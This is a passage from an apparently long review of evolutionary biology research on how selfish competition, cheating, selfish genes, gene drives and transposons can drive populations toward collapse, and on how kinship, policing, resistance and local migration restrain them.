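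Suppose that c is 1 and that b rises from 2 when the resource is depleted to 2.2 when it is full, so c/b lies between 0.45 and 0.5. A population that starts with p = 0.9 and q = 0.2 has a difference p − q of 0.7. It evolves to p = 1 and q ≈ 0.22, so everyone cooperates and the resource fills up. A population that starts with p = 0.5 and q = 0.3 has a difference of only 0.2. It evolves to p ≈ 0.42 and q = 0, so cooperation disappears and the resource collapses.

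The first outcome was impossible in the one-shot model, where the resource could at best settle at an intermediate level or oscillate. Mandal and colleagues found that, whatever the payoffs, some strategies close to tit-for-tat lead to a full resource. The improvement comes from players' ability to respond to their partners, not from the longer timescale of evolution. If p and q have to be equal, so that players ignore what their partners do, the resource collapses under the same conditions as in the one-shot model. The finding shows only that safe starting points exist, and a population of unresponsive defectors does not start at one.

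Mandal and colleagues then added rewards for cooperating with a defector and fines for defecting against a cooperator. The reward at a depleted resource must exceed the cost of cooperating to prevent complete collapse from every starting strategy. This is the earlier requirement that B be positive, since the reward minus the cost is a cooperator's advantage over a defector when the partner defects.

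Incentives can also cause oscillations. In one example, with a cost of 1 and a fine of 1.6 when the resource is depleted, a reward of 1.5 produced lasting cycles, while a reward above 1.6 brought the system to a steady state. Comparing A/B with G/H also gives a critical reward of 1.6. An outside institution provides the rewards and fines at no cost to the players, so the model does not cover who would pay for them.

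### Networks and chance

Other recent models replace the well-mixed population with a network in which individuals interact only with their neighbours. Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025), in *Coevolutionary dynamics of feedback-evolving games in structured populations*, gave everyone the same number of neighbours and assumed that depletion exactly reverses the advantage of defecting. If defecting is always the better strategy while the resource is full, the system cycles forever, regardless of the number of neighbours. With some other payoffs, the system settles at either a full resource with only cooperators or a depleted one with only defectors, depending on where it starts. In that case, having more neighbours allows more starting points to lead to the full resource if cooperators restore it quickly compared with how fast defectors deplete it. If cooperators restore it slowly, having fewer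 neighbours is better.

The resource can also be local. *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* (Betz, Fu and Masuda, 2026) gives each link between two individuals its own state, either rich or depleted. In simulations with 1,000 individuals all linked to one another, populations that started with at most 20% cooperators ended in universal defection, and those that started with at least 40% ended in universal cooperation. Populations that started with 30% could reach either outcome by chance. When each of 10,000 individuals had only ten neighbours, cooperation increased from every starting share, even 1%. With four neighbours each, cooperation moved towards an intermediate level.

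In this model, how quickly the resource changes does matter. When the links changed state slowly, the well-mixed version swung between long periods of almost complete cooperation and almost complete defection. Faster changes damped the swings and eventually removed them. The result differs from that of Weitz and colleagues partly because a link here keeps its old state for a while after the individuals at its ends change their behaviour. Forecasting a real shared resource would therefore require knowing how quickly local conditions respond, which is unimportant in the original equations.

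Chance can also disturb a population near a stable state. Wang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Stochastic fluctuations in an eco-evolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedbacks*, calculated that the variance of each type's numbers settles at a value proportional to the environment's carrying capacity. If the capacity is 100 times larger, typical fluctuations are ten times larger in absolute terms but ten times smaller as a share of the population. Large populations should therefore stay close to the predicted state. The calculation assumes a large carrying capacity and small fluctuations, so it cannot show how long a small population would survive.

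### Cooperators that win and then die out

In all of these models, more cooperation benefits the resource or the population. By contrast, *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* (Babajanyan, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which cooperators displace cheaters and the population then goes extinct.

In the model, individuals are either social or asocial, and asocial ones reproduce up to four times as fast. Individuals live in groups, which split in two when they reach a set size if the environment has room for another group. At each time step, one group dies with a fixed probability. Social members make their group less likely to be the one that dies but do not reduce the total number of group deaths, so they protect their own group only at the expense of others.

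A population of groups can persist only if a new group is more likely to reach the splitting size than to die first. Each group's risk of dying falls as the number of groups rises, so there is a minimum viable number. In the model, for groups that split at ten members, with an 80% chance of a group death at each step, this minimum is about 32 for purely social groups. If asocial individuals reproduce twice as fast, the minimum for purely asocial groups is about 16.

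If the environment has room for 25 groups, the asocial groups multiply quickly and fill it. With so many groups present, the risk to each is low, and the social groups can survive. Most of the groups that die are then asocial, and social groups gradually replace them. But a purely social population of 25 groups reproduces too slowly to replace the groups that die. As its numbers fall, the risk to each remaining group increases, and the population disappears.

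As with the competitive traits in the first section, the advantage disappears once every group has it, but the slower reproduction remains. Babajanyan and colleagues also tested an absolute advantage, in which social groups suffer fewer deaths even when every group is social. Extinction was then less common, and a stronger social trait could prevent it. A field biologist would therefore need to know whether cooperation reduces total deaths or only moves them to other groups.

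The same researchers simulated bacteria in a biofilm, a layer of cells attached to a surface. Some cells made a sticky material that kept them and their neighbours away from the top of the film, where predators could reach them, but these cells divided five times more slowly. When a mutant that made the material appeared in a film of non-producers, its type took over in 99 of 100 runs. Yet a single producer founded a new film in only 19 of 100 trials, compared with 72 for a non-producer. Full-grown films of either type were about the same size, so the producers' weakness as founders would go unnoticed until the bacteria had to colonise a new surface.

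### Myxococcus cheaters in the laboratory

The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* provides the closest experimental match to cheating that destroys a population. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. A small minority become spores, which can survive starvation, and the rest die or remain ordinary cells. As *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* explains, cheater strains produce few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with cooperators. The process depends on signals between cells, so a strain with defective signalling can benefit from the signals of others.

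Suppose that cheaters start at 1% of the population, that the ratio of cheaters to cooperators triples in each round of starvation and regrowth, and that the total number of spores is proportional to the share of cooperators. After three rounds, cheaters make up 21% of the population and spore production is still at 79% of its original level. Production falls to 12% after six rounds and below 2% after eight. The cheaters' advantage is the same in every round, but most of the decline comes after the third.

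In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites* (2003), Fiegna and Velicer mixed cheater strains with the normal type and put the mixtures through several cycles of starvation, spore formation and regrowth. They counted both types after each phase. The outcome depended on the cheater:

- Some cheaters persisted at high frequency with little effect on the total population.
- Some persisted after a major disruption of the population.
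- Some eliminated themselves, while the normal type survived.
- In the worst cases, the whole population died out.

The third outcome shows how a crash can end cheating. If a cheater cannot make enough spores alone, its population crashes once it has displaced the cooperators it depends on. If a few normal cells survive the crash, they can regrow without the cheater. Whether a mixture recovers or dies out may then depend on these few survivors, and so on chance as well as the cheater's properties.

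These experiments demonstrate the last step of evolutionary suicide, but they do not test the long evolution toward an extinction boundary that comes before it. The researchers introduced cheaters that already had large defects, whereas in the models selection erodes cooperation through many small mutations.

Evolution after a crash can also restore cooperation. In one case, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *In the Light of Evolution* (2011), a new cooperator evolved from the cheater. In another experiment described in *The Limits of Our Explanation*, continued exploitation led to a cooperator strain that suppressed the cheaters.

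A population of *Myxococcus* can fail without any cheater of this kind. Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, tested every pair of nine strains from distant natural sites, all of which formed spores well on their own. In most pairs, at least one strain strongly harmed the other, and in a majority of mixtures the harm went both ways. Spore production fell, in some cases to the point of extinction. This is closer to antagonism between strains than to the erosion of a public good, since neither strain had stopped contributing. A crash in a mixed culture is therefore not enough to identify cheating. The experimenter has to show that the suspected cheater does poorly alone and better when mixed with other strains.

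### Yeast that recover or collapse

Yeast cells that feed on sucrose make an enzyme that splits it into simpler sugars outside the cell. The producers keep a small part of these sugars, but most drift away to other cells, so yeast without *SUC2*, the gene for the enzyme, can live on what their neighbours release. In a dense population, plenty of sugar is available to all cells, and non-producers grow faster because they don't spend resources making the enzyme. Producers have the advantage when the population is sparse, because there is little shared sugar and they still have the small part they keep.

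In the resource model's terms, B is positive because producers do better among non-producers once the shared sugar is scarce. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, tested where this feedback leads by repeatedly growing mixed cultures and diluting them into fresh medium. They tracked population density and the share of producers in hundreds of populations over 50 to 100 generations.

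Large populations with enough producers spiralled towards a stable mixture of the two types. Small populations collapsed even though selection steadily increased their share of producers, because their density fell too low before there were enough producers to support growth. A rising share of producers is therefore not a reliable sign of recovery.

The non-producers had no significant effect on the equilibrium density of stable populations, but they made those populations less resilient. Mixed populations were also less able to adapt when conditions deteriorated rapidly. Cheating did not cause evolutionary suicide here, because the cheaters lost their advantage before they had eliminated the producers, but it left the population more vulnerable to collapse from another cause. The models' usual test, a plot of equilibrium density against the evolving trait, would not show this kind of harm.

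### Bacteria that acidify their surroundings

*Ecological suicide in microbes* (Ratzke, Denk and Gore, 2018) reports a much faster extinction. The researchers grew *Paenibacillus* bacteria, which change the acidity of their medium as they feed. At high density, the bacteria changed it so much that the entire population died. Helping the bacteria grow could therefore kill them, while antibiotics and other substances that slowed their growth could save them. The same mechanism also made a population of one species oscillate, and the researchers found ecological suicide in many other kinds of microbe.

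The bacteria, like Hardin's herdsmen, destroyed a condition they all depended on. But this process does not require evolution. Genetically identical cells would poison themselves in the same way, because the cause is the number of cells, not the replacement of one type by another. The original type was already unviable at the density it reached, so the deaths are not evolutionary suicide.

Selection might still have favoured the acid production earlier. A cell that digests sugar quickly gets the benefit of faster growth, while the acid affects all the cells nearby, so a strong acidifier could displace a weak one even if it later killed the whole culture. To test this, researchers could compare two strains that differ in how much acid they produce. The weaker acidifier would have to survive on its own in the same medium, and the stronger one would have to increase when rare in a mixture that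 then died out. Unless the stronger acidifier increases when rare, the deaths show only that the bacteria can ruin their own environment.

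## Mating advantages and selfish genes that reduce a population's survival

In sexual species, a gene can spread by helping its carriers mate more often or by getting into more than the usual half of their offspring. Neither advantage necessarily increases the number of offspring in the population, because a female can lay the same number of eggs regardless of which male fertilises them or which gene copies the young inherit. If the gene also lowers survival or fertility, it harms the population without any offsetting benefit.

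Competition for mates does not ease as the population thins, unlike the contests over size in Kisdi's model. If half of the males and half of the females die, there are still as many males competing for each female as before.

### The Trojan gene

In 1999, William Muir and Richard Howard of Purdue University used data from medaka, a small Japanese fish, to model what might happen if fish engineered to grow faster escaped into the wild. According to Purdue News' *Transgenic fish could threaten wild populations* (2000), 30% fewer young survived to three days of age among medaka with an added growth hormone gene than among unmodified medaka, and large males had a fourfold mating advantage. Muir and Howard had observed that advantage in unmodified medaka and assumed that modified males would share it because they were larger.

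The model predicted that the gene would spread and wipe out the population. According to India Environment Portal's *Trojan fish*, if 60 modified fish joined 60,000 wild ones, the population would go extinct in 40 generations. Muir and Howard called the gene a Trojan gene, which Muir (2001) defines in *Environmental Harm, Risk, and Hazard of GMO's* as a gene that drives a population to extinction as it spreads.

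A simplified calculation reproduces most of the result. It assumes that one copy of the gene has the full effect and that wild fish exactly replace themselves.

1. While the gene is rare, a male carrier fathers four times as many young as a wild male, and a female carrier has the usual number. The average is 2.5 times the usual number.
2. Only 70% as many of the carriers' young survive, so the number of carriers grows by a factor of 2.5 × 0.7 = 1.75 per generation.
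3. As carriers become common, the males compete mostly with one another and their advantage fades.
4. Once every fish carries the gene, no male has an advantage, and the population shrinks by 30% per generation.

| Generation | Share of fish with the gene | Fish remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 60,060 |
| 10 | 25% | 44,000 |
| 20 | 71% | 5,400 |
| 30 | 86% | 280 |
| 40 | 91% | 11 |

In general, such a gene spreads when v(m + 1)/2 is greater than 1, where m is the males' mating advantage and v is the carriers' survival relative to wild fish. With a fourfold advantage, the gene could spread even if it killed more than half of the young that inherited it.

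As in the adaptive dynamics models, the population dies out by crossing an extinction boundary, but here it crosses through one large mutation instead of many small ones. Carriers increase only while there are wild males to take matings from, which fits Gyllenberg and Parvinen's condition that a mutant's fitness must depend on the residents' type.

The prediction is much weaker if survival improves as the population thins. Suppose that wild fish leave two surviving offspring each when uncrowded, and that crowding reduces this to one. Carriers would then leave 1.4 when uncrowded, so the population would undergo evolutionary deterioration rather than extinction, shrinking only until crowding had eased enough for carriers to leave one each. *Mathematical modeling of genetic pest management through female‐specific lethality* found the same effect in simulated releases of pests that carry a lethal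 gene. Small releases only lowered the equilibrium density, because more juveniles survived in the thinner population.

A gene can also have a Trojan effect if it raises survival but reduces male fertility. National Research Council's *Animal Biotechnology* (2002) describes catfish with an added gene for antimicrobial proteins, whose survival rose from 14.8% to 40.7%. Nobody had measured their fertility. If males with the gene had 30% of normal fertility, the gene would still increase by about 79% per generation while rare, but a population in which every fish carried it would shrink by 17.5% per generation. Muir therefore warned that making modified males less fertile but not sterile might increase the danger.

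### Modified fish in tanks and ponds

The fourfold mating advantage was the least certain number in the model, and later experiments gave conflicting results. Howard and colleagues found in 2004 that modified male medaka outcompeted unmodified ones. Science News' *fishy alpha males* reports that the researchers then predicted extinction after 50 generations.

In *Full life-cycle assessment of gene flow consistent with fitness differences*, Pennington, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2010) found the opposite in two other lines of modified medaka. In one line, 53% of matings involved only the wild-type male, 27% only the modified male, and 20% both. At that ratio, and with the original 30% loss of young, a rare gene would lose almost half its share each generation.

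Pennington and colleagues also released modified fish into large tanks of wild-type medaka and let them breed. After six months, the modified fish had disappeared from three of six tanks, declined in one and increased in two. In a second, 19-month experiment, they disappeared from five of six tanks, and only one remained in the sixth. Chance alone would probably have taken longer to eliminate them. Even with the smallest population size the researchers considered, a gene with no effect on fitness would have lasted about 17 generations on average, and the experiment lasted fewer than ten.

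The populations in the tanks with modified fish declined, but so did those in the tanks without them, because of a bacterial infection. The modified and wild-type medaka also came from different stocks, whereas Howard and colleagues had compared males with the same genetic background. The modified males' poor mating success may therefore have been unrelated to the added gene.

Other species mate in ways that make a Trojan gene less likely to spread. Carp spawn in groups, and paternity tests on 1,138 offspring in *Transgenic Common Carp Do Not Have the Ability to Expand Populations* showed that males of all sizes fathered young. In some salmon, small males sneak in and fertilise eggs while larger ones fight, and Howard expected this to stop a Trojan gene.

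Muir and Howard later followed modified zebrafish in 18 populations for up to 15 generations. The modified type disappeared from all but one. Van Hoose explains in *Evolution in action* that females preferred modified males, but wild-type males chased them away. Female preference was therefore a poor guide to mating success. A model that used the measured mating success closely predicted how fast the modified type disappeared. The method of adding up gains and losses over the whole life cycle therefore worked well, even though the outcome was harmless.

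*Assessing Ecological and Evolutionary Consequences of Growth-Accelerated Genetically Engineered Fishes* (Devlin, Sundström and Leggatt, 2015) reviewed the wider evidence and found that rearing conditions can change the result. Modified salmon from ordinary tanks spawned poorly, but those raised in large seawater enclosures did as well as wild-type salmon raised the same way. Simulations also suggest that the rest of the genome can evolve to compensate for an added gene's side effects. Devlin and colleagues thought fish with moderately faster growth might pose the greatest risk, because extreme growth often causes deformities that would prevent the fish from competing.

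### Males that harm females

In the Trojan gene model, a gene that helps males mate harms their young. In many species, competition between males harms females. Kokko has argued that intense competition can harm them enough to push a population towards extinction, as Maddamsetti and Bower-Bir (2018) recount in *Parallels and promising directions in the study of genetic, cultural, and moral evolution*.

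Le Galliard, Fitze and colleagues (2005), in *Sex ratio bias, male aggression, and population collapse in lizards*, set up populations of common lizards with either more adult males or more adult females. Where males were in excess, they directed their aggression at the females, whose survival and fecundity fell. If competition between males had regulated the sex ratio, surplus males should have died or left instead. Each female's death raised the number of males per remaining female, and numerical projections from these results showed a major risk of extinction.

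Because the researchers set the sex ratio, the experiment shows the harm and its feedback on population size, but not the evolution of more harmful males. Over many generations, females could also evolve resistance to harassment.

Fossil ostracods, tiny crustaceans with a hinged shell, provide evidence over a longer timescale. In the group studied in *High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods* (Martins, Puckett and colleagues, 2018), the male's shell has to hold large sexual organs, so its size and shape indicate how much males invest in reproduction. Among 93 species from the Late Cretaceous, the estimated extinction rate was about ten times higher for species with the highest male investment than for those with the lowest.

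This correlation is some of the best evidence that sexual competition affects whether species survive, but it does not show how the extinctions happened. Heavy investment by males may have left those species less able to cope when conditions changed. In that case, their own evolution made them more vulnerable but was not enough to cause their extinction by itself.

Genes shared by males and females can also reduce a population's survival. *Directional and disruptive selection in populations structured by class and continuous ontogeny* models a species in which higher female mortality favours faster growth in females. If the same genes set the growth rate of both sexes, selection on males prevents females from growing fast enough to make up for the deaths. The population then goes extinct at lower female mortality than if the sexes could evolve separately.

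### When sexual selection protects a population

Competition for mates can also remove harmful mutations. If a mutation reduces females' egg production by 1% and males' mating success by 5%, selection against it averages 3%, three times as much as if males also lost only 1%. The mutation therefore settles at about a third of the frequency it would otherwise reach, and the population loses about a third as many eggs to it. Some males fail to mate, but this barely reduces the number of offspring because other males fertilise the eggs.

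*Sexual selection protects against extinction* (Lumley, Michalczyk and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment on flour beetles kept for six to seven years under conditions that differed only in the strength of sexual selection. The researchers then mated brothers with sisters in each generation to expose hidden harmful mutations. Families from populations with weak or no sexual selection declined rapidly, and all were extinct after ten generations. Some families from populations with strong sexual selection lasted for 20 generations.

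Competition for mates improves a population when healthy males win the matings, as in the beetles, but harms it when a trait increases mating success and reduces health, as with the Trojan gene in Muir and Howard's model. Both can happen at once in the same species, through different genes. Ostracods with high male investment may have purged mutations well and still died out sooner, because purging does not recover the resources that males use in competition.

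The beetle experiment also measured survival under inbreeding, which is a severe test of hidden mutations but provides little evidence of the harm harassment does in a large outbred population.

### Genes that bias their own inheritance

A parent with one copy of a gene normally passes it to half of its offspring, on average. Selfish genetic elements are passed on more often, so they can spread even if they harm the organism that carries them. Male house mice with one copy of the t haplotype, a group of linked genes, pass it to 90% of their offspring, according to *Meiotic drive changes sperm precedence patterns in house mice*. If females with one copy pass it to the usual 50%, the average across both sexes is 70%, or 1.4 times the normal rate. The t haplotype can therefore spread when rare even if its carriers have up to 28% fewer offspring than other mice.

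Such an element does the most damage when it sits on a sex chromosome. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some X chromosomes cause sperm carrying a Y chromosome to fail, so males with one of these X chromosomes father only daughters. All of their offspring inherit that X, instead of half. The population may grow at first, because egg production depends on the number of females. But if nine in ten fathers carry such an X, only one offspring in 20 is a son, and eventually there are too few males to fertilise the eggs.

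*Polyandry Prevents Extinction* (Price, Hurst and Wedell, 2010) describes this process in laboratory populations. When each female could mate with only one male, five of 12 populations died out within 15 generations because they ran out of males. None of the populations in which females could mate repeatedly died out, and the distorter remained much rarer in them. A male with the distorter loses about half of his sperm, which hardly matters if he is a female's only mate but is a serious handicap when his sperm compete with another male's.

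The experiment is close to a complete demonstration of evolutionary suicide. The populations were viable without the distorter, selection within them made it more common, and its spread removed the males they needed. The main artificial condition was the ban on remating.

Mutations in the DNA of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, can also reduce a population. Only mothers pass on this DNA, so selection does not directly remove a mutation that harms only males. *Introduction of a male-harming mitochondrial haplotype via 'Trojan Females' achieves population suppression* describes a use of this for pest control, in which researchers introduced fruit flies with a naturally occurring mitochondrial variant that impairs male fertility, and the population shrank. The variant persists even though it gains no advantage from the harm.

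Pest managers can also shift the sex ratio towards males. *Genetic Biocontrol for Invasive Species* describes a plan to release hormone-treated fish that produce eggs despite having two Y chromosomes. These fish would have only sons, half of which would also have two Y chromosomes. In simulations, the releases eradicated an invasive population of Nile tilapia, but people, not natural selection, would put these fish into the population.

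### Engineered gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic element, natural or engineered, that passes to more than half of its carriers' offspring. Many engineered versions include an enzyme that cuts the matching site on the other chromosome. When the cell repairs the cut, it copies the drive into the gap, so a parent that inherited one copy passes the drive to nearly all of its offspring.

Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues (2018), in *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression in caged Anopheles gambiae mosquitoes*, aimed a gene drive at a gene that females need for normal sexual development. Males that carry the drive, and most females with one copy, can reproduce and spread it. Females with two copies are sterile, so the harm is slight while the drive is rare and becomes severe once most mosquitoes carry it.

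In two caged populations, the gene drive targeting *doublesex* started at 12.5% of gene copies and reached every mosquito within 7 to 11 generations. Egg production fell as it spread, until both populations collapsed. Earlier drives against other fertility genes had failed because mutations at the target site blocked the cutting enzyme and spread. The *doublesex* site varies very little between mosquitoes, probably because most changes to it would destroy its function, and no resistant mutation took over in either population.

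*Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages as a bridge between lab and field* (Hammond, Pollegioni and colleagues, 2021) reports a repeat of the test in much larger cages, where generations overlapped and the mosquitoes had room for more natural behaviour such as swarming. The drive still eliminated the populations within a year, again without selecting for resistance. Wild populations are far larger, so even a very rare resistant mutation is more likely to arise. They are also spread over many sites, so mosquitoes from places the drive had not reached could recolonise those it had emptied.

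### Transposons that copy themselves too well

Transposons are stretches of DNA that insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. They make up much of the human genome, and extra copies can harm the host by disrupting its genes. *Cooperation, competition and enforcement in transposon evolution* (Davies, Ågren and Foster, 2026) models transposons whose copying rate can evolve. The result depended on whether the transposons share the enzymes that copy them.

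The enzyme that moves DNA transposons drifts through the cell and can move any member of the same family, including copies that made no enzyme. In another group, called LINEs, the enzyme attaches to the RNA message from which the cell has just made it, so it copies the element that encoded it.

Davies and colleagues used Hamilton's rule, which states that a costly trait spreads if rB > C, to derive the direction of selection. B is one extra copy, and r is the relatedness between that copy and the transposon whose activity produced it. The cost C is 2u, where u is the duplication rate, because at equilibrium each extra copy lowers the host's relative fitness by u, and sexual reproduction separates the two transposons after two generations on average.

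If the average genome contains n transposons, a public transposon has only a 1/n chance of being the one its enzyme copies, so r is 1/n. For a private transposon, r is 1. Selection therefore favours faster copying as long as

public: u < 1/(2n)

private: u < 1/2

With 50 transposons per genome, selection for faster copying stops once the copying rate reaches 0.01 per generation in the public case and 0.5 in the private case. Typical rates are between 0.00001 and 0.001.

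In simulations with public replication, the transposons settled into a stable mixture of duplication rates and the hosts survived. In one run, 9% of the transposons had stopped contributing any of the shared enzyme. Such cheating starves the soil microbes described in the previous section, but here it protects the host because the enzyme makes more transposons. With private replication, faster copiers repeatedly displaced slower ones until the host population died out.

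This outcome requires sexual reproduction. A very active transposon damages its host's genome, but half of its new copies are separated from it in each generation, so the harm spreads across the population. If a transposon stayed with its copies, more of the damage they cause would reduce its own chance of being passed on.

LINEs are common in living species, so something must restrain them. Davies and colleagues used published data to estimate six kinds of harm that might restrain transposons, and none was strong enough to prevent extinction. For the five that apply to RNA transposons such as LINEs, the combined harm had to be 200 times larger than the best estimate to prevent extinction. Parasites of the transposons, such as the short elements called *Alu* that use the copying enzyme of human LINEs, did not help much either. In the model, such a parasite had to capture the enzyme more than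 95% of the time to prevent the host's extinction, but only about half of the new insertions that this enzyme makes in humans are *Alu* copies.

Host suppression stopped transposons from evolving ever greater activity only if it acted late enough. When hosts prevented transposons from making RNA, transposons evolved to be more active, hosts evolved stronger suppression, and the burden of that suppression eventually drove the hosts extinct. When hosts instead destroyed the RNA or protein after the cell had made it, each successful copy wasted more and more material. This waste harmed the host, and therefore the transposon, until selection no longer favoured greater activity.

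Real genomes show signs of this conflict. Transposons produce about 3% of the RNA in the mouse germline (the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm) and 15% in the human germline, even with suppression. Male mice without the main suppression pathway cannot make sperm. These findings support the view that hosts depend on suppression, as in the model, but not the model's prediction that escalation would otherwise continue to extinction. Davies and colleagues accept that biochemical limits would eventually stop transposons from copying faster. They suggest studying species that regularly fertilise themselves, where transposons stay with their own descendants for longer and selection for faster copying should be weaker.

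## Why most populations persist

Transposons, sex-ratio distorters and harassing males all occur in species that have persisted despite them. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology* (Rankin, Bargum and Kokko, 2007) distinguishes two outcomes of such conflicts. In a collapsing tragedy, selfish behaviour continues until the shared resource is gone, which can drive the population extinct. In a component tragedy, the behaviour stops before that point, and the group persists in a worse state. Most of the natural cases in the review are component tragedies or conflicts that some restraint has kept harmless.

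The same trait can lead to persistence or collapse. In *Melipona* bees, more larvae become queens than is best for the colony, but enough still become workers to keep it running. If every larva became a queen, the colony would break down.

Some apparent restraint is self-interest. A meerkat that keeps watch while others feed may benefit directly from being alert. If so, it gains nothing by shirking, and there is no tragedy of the commons to prevent.

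### Costs to the competitor itself

Escalation stops early if the competitor pays for it. Also in 2007, Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues, in *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion*, added a personal cost to Frank's model of competition for a share of the group's output. A mutant with competitive effort z′ among residents with effort z has the fitness

w = (z′/z)^a × (1 − cz′) × R(z)

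Here a is the incentive to compete, c is the personal cost of effort, and R(z) is the group's productivity. Escalation stops when a little more effort no longer raises the mutant's fitness, which happens at

z = a / (c(1 + a))

If the personal cost c is 1 and a is 0.1, the stable effort is about 0.09. If a is 1, it is 0.5. A rare mutant does not change the group's productivity, so the stable effort does not depend on productivity, and the population may not be able to survive at that effort. For example, keeping a at 1 and halving c to 0.5 raises the stable effort to 1, which leaves no effort for anything but fighting. If reproduction depends on that leftover effort, nobody reproduces.

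The benefit of taking more can also level off. An animal with a very large territory cannot use all of it, because travelling would take too much time. Vampire bats share blood, and a well-fed bat gains little by refusing to share because it needs the meal much less than a hungry bat does. But in the harvesting model of Parvinen and Dieckmann, a consumer that takes more has no extra disadvantage, and its benefit never levels off.

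### Relatives as neighbours

When neighbours are relatives, part of the damage from a competitive gene falls on other copies of the same gene. In Frank's model, this lowers the stable competitive effort to 1 − r, where r is relatedness. The formula assumes a productive group's extra offspring can disperse and compete with the whole population. If they stay at home, they mostly crowd out one another, so restraint brings the family little benefit.

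A small extension of the model shows how much this matters. Let s be the fraction of competition between offspring that takes place within the group. The stable effort becomes

z = (1 − r) / (1 − sr)

With a relatedness of 0.5, the stable effort is 0.5 if the young compete only with outsiders and 0.67 if half of their competition is with outsiders. If none of it is, the stable effort is 1, and relatedness no longer limits it. A biologist who measures relatedness therefore also needs to know where the young compete.

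Traits that help a group of parasites can also make them more harmful to their host. Lively (2009) describes parasites that poison their rivals. Relatives poison one another less, so an infection can become more harmful when the parasites are more closely related. The same can happen when parasites cooperate to make a costly public good, such as the iron-collecting molecules called siderophores.

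### Policing

Individuals can also stop one another from competing. In many social insect colonies, workers eat eggs that other workers have laid, and legumes punish root bacteria that contribute less.

Frank's model gives an idea of how effective policing has to be. Suppose that it forces a group to divide a fraction P of its output equally, while members still compete for the rest, and that policing itself costs nothing. The stable effort is then

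z = (1 − P)(1 − r) / (r + (1 − P)(1 − r))

Without policing, a group of ten unrelated individuals (r = 0.1) produces only 10% of its potential output. Output rises to 18% if policing forces them to share half of it equally, to 53% if they must share 90%, and to 92% if they must share 99%. Half-effective policing achieves little because the output it adds also gives individuals more to compete for.

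Policing usually burdens the individual that does it, while everyone benefits when a cheater is punished. This creates a second tragedy of the commons. Punishing those who fail to punish raises the same problem, because that punishment also burdens whoever carries it out. In their review, Rankin and colleagues therefore consider policing easiest to explain when the burden is small, as with egg-eating, or when others cooperate more with individuals that punish.

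Cheaters can also evade policing. Some Cape honeybee workers stop helping the colony and reproduce instead. As fewer bees do the work, the colony collapses.

### Counter-adaptation by those harmed

A victim that resists harm benefits directly, so resistance does not have policing's free-rider problem. Genes that bias their own inheritance are an especially clear example. Such a gene benefits itself and the genes close to it on the chromosome but harms much of the rest of the genome, so mutations at many other sites can spread by suppressing it. Biologists call this the "parliament of the genes".

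The advantage of suppression can be very large. In the previous section's example of an X chromosome that produces only daughters, one offspring in 20 was a son. Every child has one father and one mother, so an average son leaves 19 times as many offspring as an average daughter. Suppose two fathers carry the distorter and have ten children each. The father without a suppressor has ten daughters. The other has a gene that restores the normal sex ratio, so he has five daughters and five sons. His sons leave as many offspring as 95 daughters would, so he will have ten times as many grandchildren as the first father.

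This works only if a suitable mutation exists before the population dies out. The fly populations that ran out of males had at most 15 generations for one to appear, and the *doublesex* gene drive targets a site where such mutations are probably rare.

Resistance can also be harmful. In Davies and colleagues' model, some hosts died out from the burden of suppressing transposons. The same risk exists when males harm females. Females that resist harassment may survive better, but if their resistance selects for more aggressive males, both sexes can end up devoting more resources to the conflict. The outcome depends on whether resistance is less of a burden than harassment. Low density may also help, since the review by Rankin and colleagues lists a case in which males gained less from harassment in a smaller population.

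### Local migration in an array of wells

Limited movement restrains competitors by keeping them in the conditions that their own behaviour creates. Benjamin Kerr and colleagues published the best-known test of this in 2006, using the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and T4, a phage, or virus that infects bacteria. They kept the two in a large array of wells, each with its own small population, and moved samples between the wells. Migrants could reach only nearby wells in one treatment and any well in the other.

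In an array of wells containing bacteria, phages that reached a well could kill all its bacteria and then had nothing left to infect. Both species could still persist across the array because wells emptied at different times and migrants restocked them. The pattern of migration affected whether they continued to coexist, since too little would have left empty wells empty, while too much would have made the wells boom and crash together, raising the risk that everything died out at once.

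The pattern of migration also changed how the phages evolved. Unrestricted migration favoured "rapacious" phages, which displaced other phages wherever they shared hosts. Local migration favoured "prudent" phages, which lost in direct competition, but a population of only prudent phages produced more viruses than a population of rapacious ones.

In a follow-up, *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*, Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues (2010) found that mutations at a single site in the phage genome, *rI*, were enough to explain why better competitors were less productive. Rapacious phages enter and leave their hosts quickly, but they wipe out the local bacteria so fast that they produce fewer new viruses overall. The *rI* mutants were more common under unrestricted migration. This is good evidence that selection can reduce productivity and that local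 migration can prevent it, but the result did not depend on the rapacious phages going extinct.

*The adaptive evolution of virulence* attributes the advantage of restraint to "self-shading". A highly infectious parasite soon uses up the uninfected hosts around it, so most of its hosts have only infected neighbours. If it cannot travel far, it then has few new hosts to infect, while milder parasites still have uninfected hosts nearby. When parasites can travel anywhere, the highly infectious strain avoids this shortage by reaching hosts that milder strains have left alive.

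*Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies* reports the same pattern in phage lambda, where a virulent strain did worse relative to a more prudent one as the environment became more structured.

This is closely related to kin selection, because offspring that stay nearby have relatives as neighbours. *Social Bacteriophages* describes the process as selection at two levels, in which rapacious phages win within a local group but groups of prudent phages eventually outcompete groups of rapacious ones. The two descriptions are compatible, and both require that restrained individuals live mostly alongside others like themselves.

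### Local migration is not always enough

Restraint also requires a penalty for unrestrained competitors. Nahum, Harding and Kerr (2011), in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, tested this with three strains of *E. coli*. One strain made toxins that killed a sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrew a resistant strain, which in turn outgrew the toxin producer.

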